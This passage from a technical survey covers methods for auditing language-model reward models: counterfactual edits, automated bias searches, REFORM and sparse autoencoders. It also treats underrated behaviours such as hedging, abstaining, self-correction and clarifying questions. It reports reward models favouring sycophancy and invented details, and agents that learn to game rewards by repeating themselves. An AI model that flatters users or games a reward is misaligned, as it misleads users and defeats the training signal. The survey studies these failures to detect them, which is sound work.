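The comparison also reveals items that the models overrate. People ranked "The Holocaust" last, but most of the models ranked it substantially higher. The method therefore finds errors in both directions, as long as the human ranking is a fair standard. The human ranking used here is a rough standard, because the site's users are not a representative sample, saw pictures of the items and answered a different question ("Which do you rank higher?").

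Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. After allowing for how positive each word is, Christian and colleagues still found this pattern in five of the ten models for "greatest" and in eight for "the worst thing ever". A good answer may therefore score lower because it is unusual.

Most behaviours a user might need take more than one word. To study longer answers, Christian and colleagues used an algorithm that swaps one token at a time to raise or lower the score. The lowest-scoring sequences it found were mostly strings of code fragments, which deserve a low score. An auditor who wants to find underrated behaviours therefore has to search for low scores only among good responses.

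### Pairs of responses that differ in one feature

Counterfactual probes can also test longer responses. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used them to study five features: length, structure (such as numbered lists), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. A language model rewrote a response to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote the result to remove that feature. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other so that any side effects of rewriting would affect both.

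Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the majority decided. Bharadwaj and colleagues then calculated two measures:

skew = share of pairs in which the reward model scores the exaggerated version higher

miscalibration = share of pairs in which the reward model and the majority of people disagree about whether the exaggerated version is better

A reward model can strongly favour a feature without being biased, because people may favour it too. The four reward models in the study preferred the version with more structure in 89.5 percent of pairs, but people mostly did too, and the models disagreed with them in only 12.6 percent. For vagueness and jargon, the models disagreed with people in more than half of the pairs. The average disagreement rate over all five features was 39.4 percent.

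Used together, the measures also show the direction of the errors. Call a pair overrated if only the reward model favours the exaggerated version, and underrated if only the people do. Then

overrated + underrated = miscalibration

overrated − underrated = skew − the rate at which people favour the exaggerated version

For sycophancy, miscalibration was 40.6 percent and the reward models' skew was slightly below the human rate. The underrated share must therefore be more than half of 40.6 percent. In at least one pair in five, people favoured the more agreeable response and the reward model did not. An auditor who looked only at the skew would have seen a figure close to the human one and missed errors in both directions. (Whether people are right to like agreeable responses is another matter.)

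Part of the bias seems to come from the public collection of preferences on which all four reward models were trained. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from that collection, when only one of the two responses was structured, people chose it 65.5 percent of the time. When only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4 percent of the time. The models appear to have exaggerated such patterns. Across the altered pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' preferences and −0.12 with people's.

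Bharadwaj and colleagues then retrained the reward models on extra pairs in which the rejected response showed the unwanted feature. Average miscalibration fell to 32.5 percent, although miscalibration rose slightly for structure and sycophancy. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five newer, high-quality reward models and still found biases involving length, sycophancy and overconfidence. They also found new biases related to answer order and towards the styles of particular language models.

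The same test would work for a behaviour the auditor considers necessary, such as correcting a false assumption in the question. If people favour the version with the correction much more often than the reward model does, the model underrates the correction. But the auditor has to think of the behaviour first.

### Changing one attribute at a time

In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2025) test a longer list of features on each comparison. They ask GPT-4o to edit two responses to the same prompt along 15 attributes, including correctness, clarity and harmlessness. For each attribute, one edit makes the higher-scoring response worse and another makes the lower-scoring response better. GPT-4o first identifies the words relevant to the attribute, then mainly changes those.

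An edit is a counterfactual if it reverses the reward model's preference and a semifactual if it doesn't. An attribute's preference flip rate is the share of comparisons in which editing that attribute reverses the preference. Jiang and colleagues calculate this rate separately for responses edited to be worse and responses edited to be better.

Improving the lower-scoring response is more useful for finding underrated behaviours, but untargeted edits to it rarely achieve much. The table shows how often at least one edited version of the lower-scoring response outscored the other response, averaged over three small reward models.

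| Dataset | Edits by attribute | Random edits by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 85% | 38% |
| Helpfulness | 98% | 23% |
| HelpSteer2 (much longer responses) | 39% | 5% |

The edits also exposed some odd preferences. In one comparison, the user asked about betting on dog fights, and the better response avoided answering directly. That response scored higher when GPT-4o made it disrespectful to the user or added incorrect information. Jiang and colleagues found a similar preference for disrespectful edits in two larger models.

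However, the flip rate can hide a behaviour that the reward model underrates. Suppose the two responses score 2.0 and 0.5, and GPT-4o improves the second. The preference stays the same whether the improved version scores 1.5 or −0.5, so both results count as semifactuals. But if it scores −0.5, the improvement has lowered the score, which is what the auditor is looking for. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their categories don't separate such cases. Recording the change in score for each edit would distinguish them.

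*RewardExplainer* trains a language model to compare two responses and name the behaviours that earned one of them the higher score, instead of using a fixed list of attributes. It then checks each suggestion by adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring response, which should raise the score, and removing it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower the score. For one reward model, 48 percent of suggestions from the best version of the trained language model passed both checks, compared with 36 percent for GPT-4o and 21 percent for the method of Jiang and colleagues.

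This procedure searches only for behaviours that raise the score. If adding a behaviour lowers the score, the suggestion counts as a failed explanation, even though the reward model may be underrating a good behaviour.

### An automated search for biases

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, also let a language model suggest the features, but they improve the suggestions over several rounds. They measure each feature A in two ways:

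R(A) = average change in the reward model's score when a response gains the feature

J(A) = share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the version with the feature, with ties counting as half

The judge is another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which stands in for human opinion. A feature A counts as a bias if the reward model favours it (R(A) > 0) and the judge does not (J(A) < 0.5).

The search runs separately for each topic, such as requests for a how-to guide:

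1. Six open language models respond to prompts on the topic, and the reward model scores their responses.
2. A language model reads the scored responses and suggests features that are more common in the high-scoring ones. After merging similar suggestions, the search keeps 64.
3. For each feature, a language model makes the smallest edit that adds it to a response. The reward model and the judge then compare the versions with and without it.
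4. The search drops features with a low R or a high J and keeps those that best combine a high R with a low J.
5. A language model proposes four variations on each survivor, and the search returns to step 3.

After five rounds, Wang and colleagues test the remaining features on new prompts, using three models to make the edits. They discard any feature whose effect could easily be due to chance, then check the rest by hand.

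This search was run on Skywork-V2-8B, which at the time led RewardBench 2, a public ranking of reward models. The search produced 17 candidate biases from 7 of the 20 topics, and 10 of them held up for both the reward model and the judge in a final test on unseen prompts.

The strangest bias was a preference for three spaces between words, which the search found in questions about politics. Its history shows how the search works:

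| Round | Feature | R | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 0.06 |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Wider gaps than usual between words | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Three spaces after each word | 0.41 | 0.03 |

The first suggestion came from a typing error in one of the sampled responses. The reward model gave lower scores to both this and the next variation, so neither was a bias, but they led to the discovery of one.

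More importantly for users, the search also found that the reward model favoured unsourced quotations from officials in responses to questions about plausible but made-up events. Wang and colleagues then tested invented details in general. Adding them raised the reward model's score by an average of 2.52, although the judge preferred the invented version only 15.6 percent of the time.

To test whether searching in several rounds helps, Wang and colleagues compared three searches that each covered 320 features. Five rounds with four variations per feature worked best, followed by three rounds with eight, and then a search that proposed all 320 at once. They ran each search only once, and only six topics produced any biases, so this is weak evidence for using more rounds.

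They also tested whether the search would miss biases they had planted for an opening such as "Sure", section headings and lists. For each feature, they gave one copy of a reward model a bonus and another copy an equal penalty, then added random noise to both. The language model in step 2 could still suggest the right feature when the noise was much larger than the bonus, but it did best when many of the sampled responses had the feature and many others lacked it. It can suggest only what appears in the samples, so it would probably miss a necessary behaviour that the six models rarely show.

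### Searching for good behaviours that score too low

The search by Wang and colleagues is designed to find bad behaviours that score too high, and other methods share this aim. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), for example, a language model receives groups of scored responses and must list only flaws that separate the higher-scoring responses from the lower-scoring ones.

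*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) gives a reason to worry more about overrating. It considers a system that generates N answers and keeps one that the reward model accepts. Let p be the share of answers that are right, α the share of wrong answers that the reward model accepts, and β the share of right answers that it rejects. An accepted answer is then right with probability

p(1 − β) / [p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α]

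The chance that an accepted answer is right doesn't depend on N, the number of answers generated, so generating more can't make up for accepting wrong ones. If 20 percent of generated answers are right (p = 0.2), 10 percent of wrong answers are accepted (α = 0.1) and no right answers are rejected (β = 0), an accepted answer is right 71 percent of the time. Rejecting right answers, the argument goes, only means that the system has to generate more.

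That is true if α is zero, but otherwise the two errors interact. With α still at 0.1, raising β from 0 to 0.9 cuts the probability from 71 to 20 percent. The argument also depends on rejections being random. If the reward model rejects every answer that shows a necessary behaviour, generating more answers won't help.

The definition of a bias used by Wang and colleagues covers underrated behaviours in principle, because leaving a behaviour out is also a feature. If adding A lowers the score by 1 and the judge prefers the version with A 80 percent of the time, then "leaves out A" has R = 1 and J = 0.2, which makes it a bias. But their search is unlikely to find this bias, because the search creates pairs by adding a feature to responses assumed to lack it. If most responses already leave out A, adding the feature "leaves out A" doesn't change them.

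A better approach is to reverse the search, so that it looks for features with R(A) < 0 and J(A) > 0.5. Most of the steps need only small changes:

- **Suggestions.** Wang and colleagues show the language model the scores upside down and ask what the seemingly low-scoring responses have in common, which encourages it to think of flaws. The reversed search would keep the scores upside down but ask about the seemingly high-scoring responses. The model would then look for merits in the responses that really scored lowest.
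- **Selection.** The search would drop features with a high R or a low J and keep those that best combine a low R with a high J.
- **Final test.** Both statistical tests would have to check for effects in the opposite direction.

The edits would still add the feature to a response, but good behaviours are harder to add than bad ones. Adding a useful check to a proof takes more skill than putting three spaces between words, which any language model can do. A clumsy edit may deserve its low score. The judge sees the same edit, which offers some protection against mistaking a deserved low score for a bias.

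The judge may also share the reward model's bias, in which case J stays below 0.5 and the search discards the feature. In the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, three language model judges favoured the sycophantic version about 75 to 85 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for people. A reversed search would therefore benefit from human judgements, at least in the final test.

The choice of prompts matters too, because a behaviour may be necessary in some situations and unwanted in others. Suppose one prompt in ten requires it, and the judge always prefers it there but only 40 percent of the time elsewhere. Then J is 0.46 across all prompts, and the search rejects the behaviour. Searching one topic at a time, as Wang and colleagues do, helps. They found, for example, that Skywork-V2-8B strongly favoured lists in how-to guides but not across a broad mixture of prompts.

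Even a clearly negative R doesn't prove that the reward model rules out the behaviour. A minimal edit adds the behaviour and keeps everything else the same, so it may leave out the benefit. Suppose adding a check to a calculation lowers the score by 0.3, but correcting the mistake it reveals raises the score by 1.0. The edit captures only the loss, much as the first three moves of the corridor detour bring only penalties. The auditor should therefore also compare complete responses, including the best available one that uses the behaviour and the highest-scoring one that omits it and fails.

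### Generating misjudged responses

Another way to find underrated responses is to generate them using the reward model's scores as a guide. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) does this with REFORM, a method that looks for both good responses scored too low and bad responses scored too high.

To find a good response with a low score, REFORM starts with a language model trained to write good responses. At each step, this model proposes its most likely next tokens. REFORM scores the text so far with each of them added and picks a token that keeps the score low, with an extra term to keep the text fluent. The language model is supposed to keep the response good while the choice of tokens drives its score down. The result counts as a failure of the reward model if

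score of the new good response < score of the original bad response

REFORM reverses the procedure to generate bad responses with high scores. It uses a language model trained on flipped preferences and picks tokens that keep the score high.

Pathmanathan and Huang give the example of a request for bomb-making instructions. A refusal that puts "DANGEROUS" and "BOMB" in capitals is still a good response, but it may get a low score. Christian and colleagues' search for low-scoring text ended in code fragments because, unlike Pathmanathan and Huang's method, it had no language model to keep the text sensible.

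They tested REFORM on reward models trained on two safety datasets, using Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 to check whether the generated responses were still good or bad as intended. They compared it with random changes and with attribute-based edits in the style of Jiang and colleagues. All three methods could find bad responses that scored too high, but only REFORM found good responses that scored too low. This suggests that general ideas about what reward models score highly are a poor guide to what a particular model underrates.

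REFORM also uses the misjudged responses as extra training data. It generates them for only 5 percent of the original comparisons, then labels them correctly and retrains the model. In *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves* (2025), the first version of the paper, the retrained models were more robust on average to padding, repetition and misspelling, though slightly less robust to capital letters. Accuracy on ordinary comparisons fell from 63.3 to 62.7 percent on one dataset and from 68.8 to 67.0 percent on the other.

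Errors are fairly easy to find at accuracies this low, so REFORM may work less well on stronger reward models. It also scores unfinished text with a model trained on complete responses, which Pathmanathan and Huang accept as an imperfect shortcut. It can produce only what its language model is likely to write, so if that model never shows a necessary behaviour, REFORM won't reveal that the behaviour scores too low, just as the tree search of Wehner and colleagues ignores moves that the trained policy almost never makes.

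REFORM finds individual failures but doesn't explain them. An auditor could ask a language model what a batch of underrated responses have in common, then test its suggestions with altered pairs. The batch would also be a good starting point for a reversed version of the automated search.

### Features inside the reward model

All these methods treat the reward model as a black box. Riggs and Brinkmann (2024), in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, looked inside one with about 7 billion parameters. Each layer of such a network represents a piece of text as a list of about 4,000 numbers, which mean little individually. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild this list from a few features, here chosen from a set of 32,000. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as repeated text.

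To find the features that most affect the score, Riggs and Brinkmann first estimated the effect of each of the 32,000 with a quick approximation. They then removed the top 300 one at a time and measured how the score changed. If the score rose when they removed a feature, that feature had been lowering it.

This works equally well for features that raise the score and features that lower it. Those that raised it included "Thank you. No problem!" and admissions that the user was right and the assistant wrong. Adding such phrases to a correct answer about the capital of France increased its score. Features that lowered the score included repeated text, the words "I don't know" and several parts of web addresses.

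The penalty for web addresses looks like a bias against something users sometimes need. A reader of the post traced it to the training data. In 940 comparisons, only the rejected response contained an address beginning with "https://", and in 199 only the preferred one did. A Bradley–Terry model with no other information would lower a response's score by ln(940/199), or about 1.55, for including such an address. This penalty favors the response people preferred in most of these comparisons, but the one they rejected in 17 percent. It also lowers the score of any response that provides a link the user asked for.

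The features explained only part of the differences in score. Removing the five strongest web-address features did not close the score gap between responses with and without an address. Riggs and Brinkmann examined only the 2,000 comparisons with the largest score differences, and the reward model was weak by later standards. Other readers questioned whether the method finds more than an auditor would by reading high-scoring responses and testing the obvious guesses. Wang and colleagues report that their early attempts to find undesirable features this way were less fruitful than their automated search.

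Sparse autoencoders may be more useful for checking altered pairs. Someone who shortens a response might also remove its final full stop without noticing, and an auditor can see from the features that the edit changed two things that affect the score. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds the autoencoder into the reward model, so that an auditor can trace each score to a few features. *SAFER* (2025) uses one to identify the features related to safety.

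A feature has a measurable effect only on text that activates it, so an auditor testing whether a reward model gives lower scores to a necessary behaviour has to supply responses that show it.

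## Required behaviours that language reward models score too low

A low score makes a response rarer but does not remove it. With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, training maximises the average of

r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π₀(y))

Here y is a response to a given prompt, r(y) is its score, π₀(y) and π(y) are its probabilities under the starting model and the trained one, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy is

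π\*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, solve the second formula for r(y) and put the result into the first. The average becomes β ln Z minus β times the average of ln(π(y)/π\*(y)). That last average is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π\*.

Any response that the starting model could produce therefore keeps some probability, and "ruled out" becomes a matter of degree. What changes is the odds between two responses A and B, which training multiplies by

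exp((r(A) − r(B))/β)

Suppose the starting model hedges in 20 percent of its answers, and every hedged answer scores 5.89 less than every unhedged one. (The figure comes from a real reward model, described below.) The effect depends heavily on β:

| β | Cut in the odds of hedging | Share of answers still hedged |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8-fold | 12% |
| 1 | about 360-fold | 0.07% |
| 0.1 | about 4 × 10²⁵-fold | practically none |

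As β approaches 0, the highest-scoring response receives all the probability, and the all-or-nothing definition applies again. Real training usually stops before it reaches the best policy, so these figures describe the policy that training moves toward.

Reward scales also differ between models. Multiplying every score by 10 has the same effect as dividing β by 10, so a gap of 5.89 may be very large for one reward model and ordinary for another. Counting how often each model ranks a pair wrongly is a better way to compare them.

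### Hedged answers

People use hedges to decide which answers to check. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) showed 25 people trivia questions with only the opening of an AI's answer. Participants chose to rely on the AI nearly 90 percent of the time after a confident opening such as "I'm certain it's", and just as often after a plain one. After a hedged opening, they chose to look the answer up about 90 percent of the time. A wrong answer without a hedge is therefore likely to mislead.

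Zhou and colleagues then gave such openings to an open-source reward model built on DeBERTa, a small language model. The mean score was 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for confident ones and −1.86 for hedged ones, a gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged statements.

The human labels in the reward model's training data also favour plain text over hedged text, but only slightly. Hedges appeared in 5.02 percent of the rejected texts and 4.47 percent of the preferred ones, and people chose hedged text 9 percent less often than plain text. Preferences that weak would justify a Bradley–Terry gap of roughly 0.1 to 0.2. A gap of 5.89 implies that people would choose the plain version 99.7 percent of the time. The test itself may account for part of the excess gap, because openings like "I think it's" contain no answer and look little like the training texts.

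Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found a related bias using complete responses. They made two copies of each response that differed only in an added confidence rating, chosen at random from a high range (7 to 10) for one and a low range (0 to 3) for the other. The reward models consistently gave the high-confidence copy a higher score, whether or not people had preferred the response.

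One of their two remedies retrains the reward model to favour high ratings on preferred responses and low ratings on rejected ones. The other leaves the reward model alone and corrects its score during training:

corrected score = r + 2(r − m)(s − 0.5)

where r is the score without the rating, m is a running average of recent scores and s is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. With m = 0 and s = 0.9, a response that scores 1 rises to 1.8 and one that scores −1 falls to −1.8. Both remedies improved calibration, the match between stated confidence and accuracy, without a general loss of accuracy. But the second takes an above-average score as a sign that the response is good, so where the reward model misjudges an answer, the correction encourages the wrong level of confidence.

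These reward models are old. Fein and colleagues tested the same DeBERTa model and four much stronger ones. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of correct answers and compared them with wrong answers stated directly. The table shows their results averaged over four sets of questions.

| Reward model | Hedged correct answer beats direct wrong one | Accuracy lost through the hedge |
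|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 40% | 9.4 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 28% | 30.6 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 53% | 23.1 points |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 52% | 22.6 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 46% | 27.1 points |

Better reward models still have this problem. Skywork-Llama-8B, the highest-ranked of the five, scored a hedged correct answer above a direct wrong one in only 26.5 percent of cases on grade-school maths. DeBERTa's accuracy fell the least when correct answers were hedged, but only because it ranked even unhedged correct answers above wrong ones just half the time.

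Some penalty for hedging is reasonable, because a correct answer is more useful without a hedge. But the reward models also penalize hedges on wrong answers. On MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, Skywork-Llama-8B scored a wrong answer higher with the hedge only 2.4 percent of the time. Under this reward, a hedge nearly always lowers the score of both right and wrong answers, so hedging does not raise a chat model's expected score at any level of doubt. The one clear exception in the study is AllenAI-Llama-8B on PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions, where it scored the hedged version of a wrong answer higher 62.6 percent of the time.

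The bias turned out to be fairly easy to remove. Fein and colleagues averaged the reward model's internal representation over hedged answers and over direct ones, and took the difference as a direction p, scaled to length 1. They then removed that direction from the representation h of every response:

h′ = h − (p·h)p

The average accuracy loss from hedging fell below 2 points for every model, and accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1 percent. The corrected models also scored hedges more sensibly. On MMLU, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the direct version of a correct answer above the hedged one 65.4 percent of the time on questions it had ranked correctly, and 33.7 percent of the time on questions it had ranked incorrectly.

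A developer may also penalise hedging on purpose. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trains a model to describe images and allows each caption a certain number of hedges based on its length. Each extra hedge multiplies the reward by about 0.905, so five reduce it to 61 percent of its original value. This is meant to stop the model from gaming the judge with vague captions. An auditor who finds a low score for hedging should check whether it applies to every hedge or only to excessive ones.

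### Saying "I don't know"

Sometimes the right response is to give no answer, not even a hedged one. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) tested whether 11 frontier models from 2025 would abstain when doing so clearly gave the higher expected score. A correct answer scored 1 point, "I don't know" scored 0, and a wrong answer lost λ points. They told the models the penalty and asked them to maximise their expected score.

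With probability p of being right, answering is worth p − λ(1 − p) on average, so a model should answer only if

p > λ/(1 + λ)

If λ is the penalty for a wrong answer, answering scores better on average than abstaining only when the model's chance of being right is above 50 percent at λ = 1, or 99 percent at λ = 100. At λ = 100, a model that always answers and is right 90 percent of the time averages −9.1 points per question, while one that always abstains gets 0. Yet as the penalty rose from 1 to 100, the models typically still abstained on less than 1 percent of questions and got more than 10 percent wrong.

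Both reward models and checkable rewards can discourage a language model from admitting that it doesn't know an answer. Riggs and Brinkmann found that the words "I don't know" lowered the score in the reward model they examined. Developers also train frontier models on checkable rewards, which a program computes by comparing the final answer with a known solution. These rewards usually give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess can never score lower than an abstention. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that the benchmarks it reviews don't reward abstaining either, which matters when a benchmark is also used as training data.

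The effect on training is easy to calculate. GRPO, a common training method, samples several responses to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose a group of eight contains two correct answers, five wrong ones and one abstention:

| Response | Usual reward | Relative to average | Reward with λ = 1 | Relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | +0.75 | 1 | +1.375 |
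| "I don't know" | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | +0.375 |
| Wrong | 0 | −0.25 | −1 | −0.625 |

Under the usual reward, training discourages the abstention exactly as much as a wrong answer. With a penalty for errors, it encourages the abstention.

Mohamadi and colleagues confirmed this by training a small model on logic puzzles with different penalties (λ) and no reward model. At λ = 0, it almost never abstained and got about 15 percent of the puzzles wrong. At λ = 1, its errors fell below 2 percent, and it abstained on about 10 percent of the easier puzzles and 60 percent of the harder ones. The trade-off was less favourable on competition maths, where raising λ from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4 to 2.75 percent, but the model then abstained on 34 percent of the problems.

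A checkable reward is therefore enough to produce a model that never abstains, so the behaviour of the 11 frontier models is not evidence of a biased reward model. A reward model may well add to the effect, but measuring how much would require training the same starting model with each kind of reward and comparing the results.

At λ = 20 the puzzle model abstained on everything and scored 0, but the reward did not rule out answering. When Mohamadi and colleagues used a penalty of 20 to score the model trained at λ = 10, it averaged 0.559. Selective answering was still the better strategy under that reward, but training had failed to find it.

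Paying for abstention directly carries a similar risk. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied rewards that pay r for a correct answer and b for "I don't know", which no program can check. If the model is right with probability p when it answers, answering pays better on average when

p·r/b > 1

Their small model started with 70.1 percent accuracy on grade-school maths, so with r = 1 the break-even reward for abstaining is about 0.70. They tested the rule there and in six other set-ups with the same structure. No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse, defined on the maths problems as answering 20 percent or fewer. Some runs with a ratio slightly below 1 also avoided collapse, because the model became more accurate during training.

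By this rule, a reward that gives the same score to correct answers and abstentions should push a model to abstain whenever it might be wrong. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) uses such a reward, with 1 for a correct answer or an admission of uncertainty and 0 for a wrong answer. After training, the language model Qwen3-8B abstained on 55.2 percent of the questions in PopQA, a factual quiz, but still answered the rest, and its accuracy on those rose from 22.3 to 40.2 percent. The paper attributes the model's continued answering to the penalty for moving away from the starting model. This is consistent with the exponential formula, because correct answers and abstentions earn the same reward, so the ideal policy keeps the starting odds between them and makes only wrong answers rarer.

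Some rewards rule out an honest "I don't know". *Abstain-R1* (2026) gives a model 0.3 for abstaining when a question lacks information needed to answer it, or 1 if the model also correctly explains what is missing. When the question is answerable, a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" −1. The penalty is meant to prevent needless refusals, but it also means that a model that can tell a question is answerable but can't work out the answer scores higher by guessing.

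### Correcting a mistake

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. Many of these models are trained on labels that mark every step after the first mistake as wrong, so they give little or no credit when a language model goes back and corrects its error.

How the step scores combine matters as much as the labels. A system that picks the best of several solutions usually takes the lowest step score or the product of all of them. Here are three invented cases with five steps each:

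| Solution | Step scores | Lowest | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, no obvious slip | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Mistake corrected, later steps scored on merit | 0.95, 0.95, 0.1, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.78 |
| Mistake corrected, later steps scored as lost | 0.95, 0.95, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.0009 | 0.44 |

The wrong solution has a higher average score, lowest score and product of scores than the corrected one. Better labels for the later steps make the averages nearly equal, but they can't raise the corrected solution's lowest score, and its product remains much lower.

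In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) build a process reward model on the principle that a chain of reasoning is correct only if every step is. They train it on whether the final answer was right, without labels for individual steps. On average, it locates the first error in a chain better than earlier models trained the same way. In an appendix, they concede that the principle fails in its strict form when a later step corrects an earlier mistake, because the chain contains an error but still reaches the right answer.

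Jia and colleagues suggest scoring only the claims that the solution still relies on. After each step, the system would delete any retracted claims, rewrite the rest as a straightforward argument and estimate the probability that it contains an error. A correction would lower that probability, so it would count as progress. This would remove the bias in principle, but they do not test it.

Another of their experiments suggests that adding corrected solutions to the training data might not be enough. To imitate noisy data, they replaced up to 20 percent of the correct solutions with flawed ones still labelled correct. The score for finding first errors fell only from 64.3 to 62.0. A solution that recovers from a mistake also contains an error and is labelled correct, so the same robustness could lead the model to keep giving such solutions low scores.

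*Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025) tested two ways of using a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, to train a model on maths problems that include pictures. One added the average step score to the reward for the final answer, and the other rewarded each step separately. Both led to lower test accuracy than the final-answer reward alone, and the solutions became shorter, with fewer steps.

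The paper attributes the problem to the training labels. Steps after a first error seldom lead to a right answer, so the process reward model learned to score the later parts of a solution cautiously, which encouraged what the paper calls more passive reasoning. About 302,000 of the model's 1.1 million training examples contained a planted error, with every later step labelled as incorrect. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment measured length and accuracy and did not count how often errors were corrected.

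The paper's remedy uses the step scores only to detect a sharp drop. A correct answer receives 1 without such a drop and 1 − γ with one, and a wrong answer receives 0. A solution with a mistake that is later corrected probably causes a drop, so it may still lose γ. But as long as γ is below 1, it receives more than a wrong answer, and the reward no longer rules out recovery.

Not every process reward model discourages second thoughts. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, define a wrong state as one from which the solution can no longer reach the right answer. If h is the estimated probability that a step enters such a state, given that no earlier step did, the step earns

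reward = ln(1 − h)

This is never positive, so later steps can't make up for an earlier loss. A step with h = 0.9 permanently lowers the total by 2.3. By the definition, though, a mistake that the model can still fix isn't a wrong state and should receive only a small penalty. Whether the penalty is small depends on how well the reward model distinguishes fixable mistakes from fatal ones.

During training on this reward, accuracy improved and phrases such as "let's check" became steadily more common. These phrases hardly increased under two other process reward models trained on the same data. That comparison is hard to interpret because the agents trained with those two models learned to collect reward by repeating themselves, and their accuracy collapsed. Counting phrases also doesn't show that the model corrected any errors. *First Try Matters* (2025) separates the steps up to a model's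 first candidate answer from the reflection that follows, and its results challenge the belief that models correct their errors mainly through reflection.

In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) use a language model to judge where an error carries over into later steps and where it stops, so that sound steps after a correction can be labelled correct. They collected 1.7 million examples labelled this way and trained a process reward model on them. Labels from sampled continuations can instead give wrong steps too much credit. A step counts as good if the model can reach the right answer from it, even if the model does so by fixing that step's mistake later. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) removes that credit from the wrong step. An auditor should check that the mistake scores low and its correction scores high.

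### Asking a clarifying question

A clarifying question helps only in a later turn, after the user has replied. If a reward model scores one response at a time, its score can reflect the delay but not the better answer that follows, so there is good reason to expect low scores. But no one seems to have published reward-model scores for clarifying questions comparable to those for hedging.

Turning people's judgements into labels by majority vote could produce the bias even if every judgement is sensible. Suppose three users ask the same ambiguous question, and two mean one thing while the third means another. A clarifying question would lead to the right answer for all three, but the first two may prefer a direct answer to their reading because it is quicker. If they do, the direct answer wins the vote even though it fails the third user.

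*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) changes the labels to depend on the answer users finally receive, after simulated users have replied to any clarifying question. It ranks responses by the share of users who end up with the answer they expected. In the example, that share is 100 percent for the clarifying question and 67 percent for the direct answer. Ties go to the direct answer, so a model gains nothing by asking when the request is already clear.

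Other researchers write the preference for asking into the reward. In *When and What to Ask* (2026), the training requests omit important details, and a language model judges each turn. Answering too early scores −2.0, an irrelevant question scores −0.8, and a question that covers at least one missing detail scores 0.8, or 1.0 if it covers them all. At β = 1, the gap of 3.0 between a premature answer and the best question would multiply the odds of asking by about 20. A separate reward for the last turn discourages the model from asking questions forever.

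Asking too many questions also wastes the user's time. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), a benchmark of how well models decide when to ask, found that models with high accuracy aren't always good at this. Llama 4 Scout, for example, often succeeded but scored lower overall because its conversations were longer than necessary.

An auditor could measure the bias with a test like the one for hedging. For each ambiguous request, the reward model would score a clarifying question and a direct answer to each plausible reading. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) includes a prompt for identifying clarifying replies, which could help collect real examples. The request doesn't show which reading the user meant, so a fair score for a direct answer would be its average value over the users who might have sent that request. If a clarifying question scores below even the answer to the least likely reading,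 the reward model is penalising the question itself.

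## How far the audits scale

A reward map of Mountain Car with 100 values for each of its two variables has 10⁴ points. A task with six variables needs 10¹² points at the same resolution. A computer that scores a million states per second would finish the Mountain Car map in a hundredth of a second and the six-variable map in about 12 days. A map with eight variables would take more than 300 years.

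The number of possible text answers grows even faster with length. Christian and colleagues could score every one-token answer to a question because a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows only 128,000 of them. There are about 1.6 × 10¹⁰ two-token answers and 2.1 × 10¹⁵ three-token answers. At 1,000 answers a second, scoring every one-token answer to a single prompt takes about two minutes, every two-token answer about six months, and every three-token answer about 66,000 years.

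### Slices, projections and samples

In a larger task, an auditor can plot a slice, which varies two variables and holds the rest fixed. With six variables and 100 values of each, plotting one slice for each of the 15 pairs takes 150,000 scores, compared with 10¹² for every combination. A projection also shows only one or two variables, but it averages the reward over the others.

Both can hide an effect that depends on two variables jointly. Suppose a robot has to steer through a door. The door's position d runs from −1 (far left) to 1 (far right), the steering t runs from −1 (left) to 1 (right), and the learned reward for each step is −d·t:

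| | Steer left | Straight on | Steer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door on the left | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Door straight ahead | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Door on the right | 1 | 0 | −1 |
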